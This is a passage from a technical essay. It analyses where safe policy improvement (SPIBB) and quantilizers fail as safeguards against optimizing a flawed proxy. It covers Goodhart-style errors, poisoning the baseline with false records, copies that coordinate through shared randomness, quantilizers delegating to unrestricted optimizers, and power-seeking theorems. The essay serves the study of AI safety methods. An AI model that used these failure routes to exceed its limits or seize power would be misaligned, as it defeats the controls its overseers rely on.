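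Safe policy improvement has no guarantee against this adversary, because the guarantees it provides cover only recorded rewards. With 10,000 records and a harm of 20 on C, SPIBB incurs the full 20. With 1,000 records, SPIBB looked like the best method only because the harm was on an action too rare for SPIBB to change its probability. The adversary can instead put a harm of about 2.2 on B, which SPIBB chooses eleven times as often as the baseline does. The expected true cost is then 2.2 and the true value about −1.5, which is worse than the quantilizer's.

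### An optimizer that searches for the proxy's errors

A *searched proxy* is one whose errors an optimizer looks for and exploits. An optimizer that only looks for high scores will often find these errors, so nobody needs to place the harm deliberately.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong:

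- *Regressional*: the proxy is a noisy measure, so the option with the best score is usually worse than it looks.
- *Extremal*: strong optimization reaches unusual options, for which the proxy no longer tracks the goal.
- *Causal*: proxy and goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- *Adversarial*: some other agent manipulates the proxy.

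SPIBB protects against the regressional kind when the noise comes from having too few records. Its theorem allows for errors in every state-action pair at once, so an optimizer can search all the policies the theorem covers without weakening the guarantee. But SPIBB gives no protection when the recorded reward is wrong. In the A-B-C problem, SPIBB with 10,000 records finds C, where the proxy's error is worst, because it has enough data to rank C accurately by the proxy's mistaken score.

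Demski and Garrabrant present quantilization as a response to the extremal kind. The proof of the cost bound assumes nothing about how the system ranks actions. Even if an adversary rewrote the proxy to give the most harmful actions the highest scores, no action could become more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline. A more powerful search therefore cannot raise the limit of k/q. Demski and Garrabrant call a method *robust to scaling up* if it still works when the system gets better at optimizing. The quantilizer's bound has this property in a single decision.

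A quantilizer keeps its cost guarantee only if the candidates come from the trusted source and the optimizer just ranks them. Suppose instead that a planner searches for high-scoring plans and then picks at random from the best tenth of those it found. The baseline is then the planner's own search, and nobody has shown that its plans have a low expected true cost.

A large enough set of actions also makes k hard to estimate. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large search space is sure to contain some options that implement adversarial strategies, which may appear harmless under weak optimization or during tests. Suppose the baseline takes such an action one time in a million, and the action has a true cost of a million. This adds 1 to the expected true cost, so k in the A-B-C problem is 1.2 instead of 0.2, and the 0.1-quantilizer's limit is 12 instead of 2. But 10,000 samples from the baseline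 would miss the action 99 per cent of the time. The bound would still hold for the true k, but designers who missed the action would calculate the limit from an estimate of k that was too low.

A Bayesian system could instead avoid actions that seem likely to be overrated, but unlike a quantilizer, it would have to assign probabilities to different errors in the proxy. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that these probabilities would remain reliable for proposals that an optimizer has selected to look good according to them. They think human judgement would fail in the same situation.

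### An adversary that shapes the baseline

Both guarantees fail if someone can tamper with the baseline. Suppose an attacker adds 40 false records of C to the dataset of 1,000 records, in which C appears ten times. C now appears 50 times, which meets the threshold, so SPIBB always chooses it. A quantilizer built from the same records estimates C's share at 4.8 per cent and chooses it 48 per cent of the time. Its expected true cost is 9.6, or 48 times that of the real baseline. The cost bound still holds relative to the corrupted baseline, which nobody had reason to trust.

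Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how anyone would estimate its average error or choose an acceptable level of risk. Human demonstrations and language models trained on them are the obvious candidates, but a language model may behave worse than the humans it learned from.

They also worry that lowering q appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the A-B-C problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses C only 2 per cent of the time. Even an operator who would notice the harm at once has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 20 runs, and the scores would be a little better than before. At q = 0.1, five harmless runs in a row have a probability of 59 per cent, and each would probably score 0.7. Those results would encourage the operator to lower q again. Taylor's rule avoids this temptation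 by setting q from k, but only if the designers choose k beforehand and do not revise it because the first runs went well.

Another objection is that a quantilizer may build agents that don't quantilize. Demski and Garrabrant think quantilization is unlikely to *tile*, meaning that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or makes another agent. If the baseline rarely builds optimizers, the density-ratio cap ensures that the quantilizer rarely does too, but AI developers build them as part of their ordinary work. Suppose the baseline is AI developers, one in 20 of their plans hands the task to an unrestricted optimizer, and these plans score best. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose such a plan half the time.

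### Coordination across decisions

Choices that are harmless one by one can also cause harm in combination, as in Taylor's stock-trading example. Coordination makes this worse than the factor of (1/q)^T suggests. Suppose two copies of a 0.1-quantilizer act at the same time in the A-B-C problem, and serious harm occurs only if both choose C. Two independent people following the baseline would both choose C one time in 10,000. Two independent quantilizers would do so one time in 100, or 100 times as often.

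But if both copies use the same random number to choose, they choose C together one time in ten, or 1,000 times as often as the baseline, even though each copy stays within the tenfold cap. The product bound applies only if the copies choose independently, and two copies of the same software could easily share a source of randomness or communicate. To restore the tenfold limit, the designers would have to quantilize the pair's joint action, with two independent people as the baseline. For a thousand copies, they would have to rank the combined plans of all of them.

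SPIBB's theorem covers whole episodes, so it applies to rewards that depend on several actions if the recorded states contain the relevant history. It does not cover coordinated harm that the rewards omit. The theorem also assumes that the environment behaves as it did when the baseline collected the data, which may be false when many systems switch to a new policy at once. For example, if a thousand trading systems all switch from A to C on the same morning, prices will not respond as they did when one trader in a hundred chose C.

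### Do quantilizers seek power?

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove a result that seems to count against quantilizers, whatever their designers intend. They call a decision-maker *retargetable* if changing a setting, such as its utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

The simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and in four of them the best ending requires survival. Staying alive counts as seeking power here because it keeps more options open. More generally, if the outcomes that require power contain n copies of those that do not, then at least n times as many rearrangements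 of any utility function favour the outcomes that require power as favour the others. The proof covers maximizers, minimizers, satisficers, best-of-N sampling and quantilizers.

The quantilizer in this theorem has a uniform baseline, which makes every available outcome equally likely. If 99 of 100 outcomes require power, a random draw from that baseline is one of them 99 per cent of the time, before any optimization. Trusted people might choose such an outcome one time in 1,000. With them as the baseline, a 0.1-quantilizer would choose one at most 1 per cent of the time under every utility function, so the theorem's conclusion would be false for it. The theorem is a good reason not to quantilize over a uniform distribution of plans, but it does not show that quantilizing a trusted baseline leads to power-seeking.

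Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that several theorems of this kind, including theirs, do not establish the claim about power-seeking that arguments for existential risk require. The Pac-Man example illustrates one gap, because four of the six arrangements favour survival, but this count does not show which arrangement a designer would choose.

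A harder objection to quantilizers concerns how people would use them. Suppose the baseline does nothing useful 99 per cent of the time, something useful and safe 0.9 per cent of the time, and something useful that involves seizing power 0.1 per cent of the time. Users who rerun the system until it does something useful are in effect using a different baseline, in which one action in ten involves seizing power. A 0.1-quantilizer of that baseline could seize power every time. The designers therefore need a baseline that is safe even when restricted to its useful actions.

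SPIBB is stricter at first. If the baseline seizes power in one particular way one time in 1,000, SPIBB with N∧ = 50 cannot choose that action more often until the dataset has about 50,000 records. After that, SPIBB may choose it every time.
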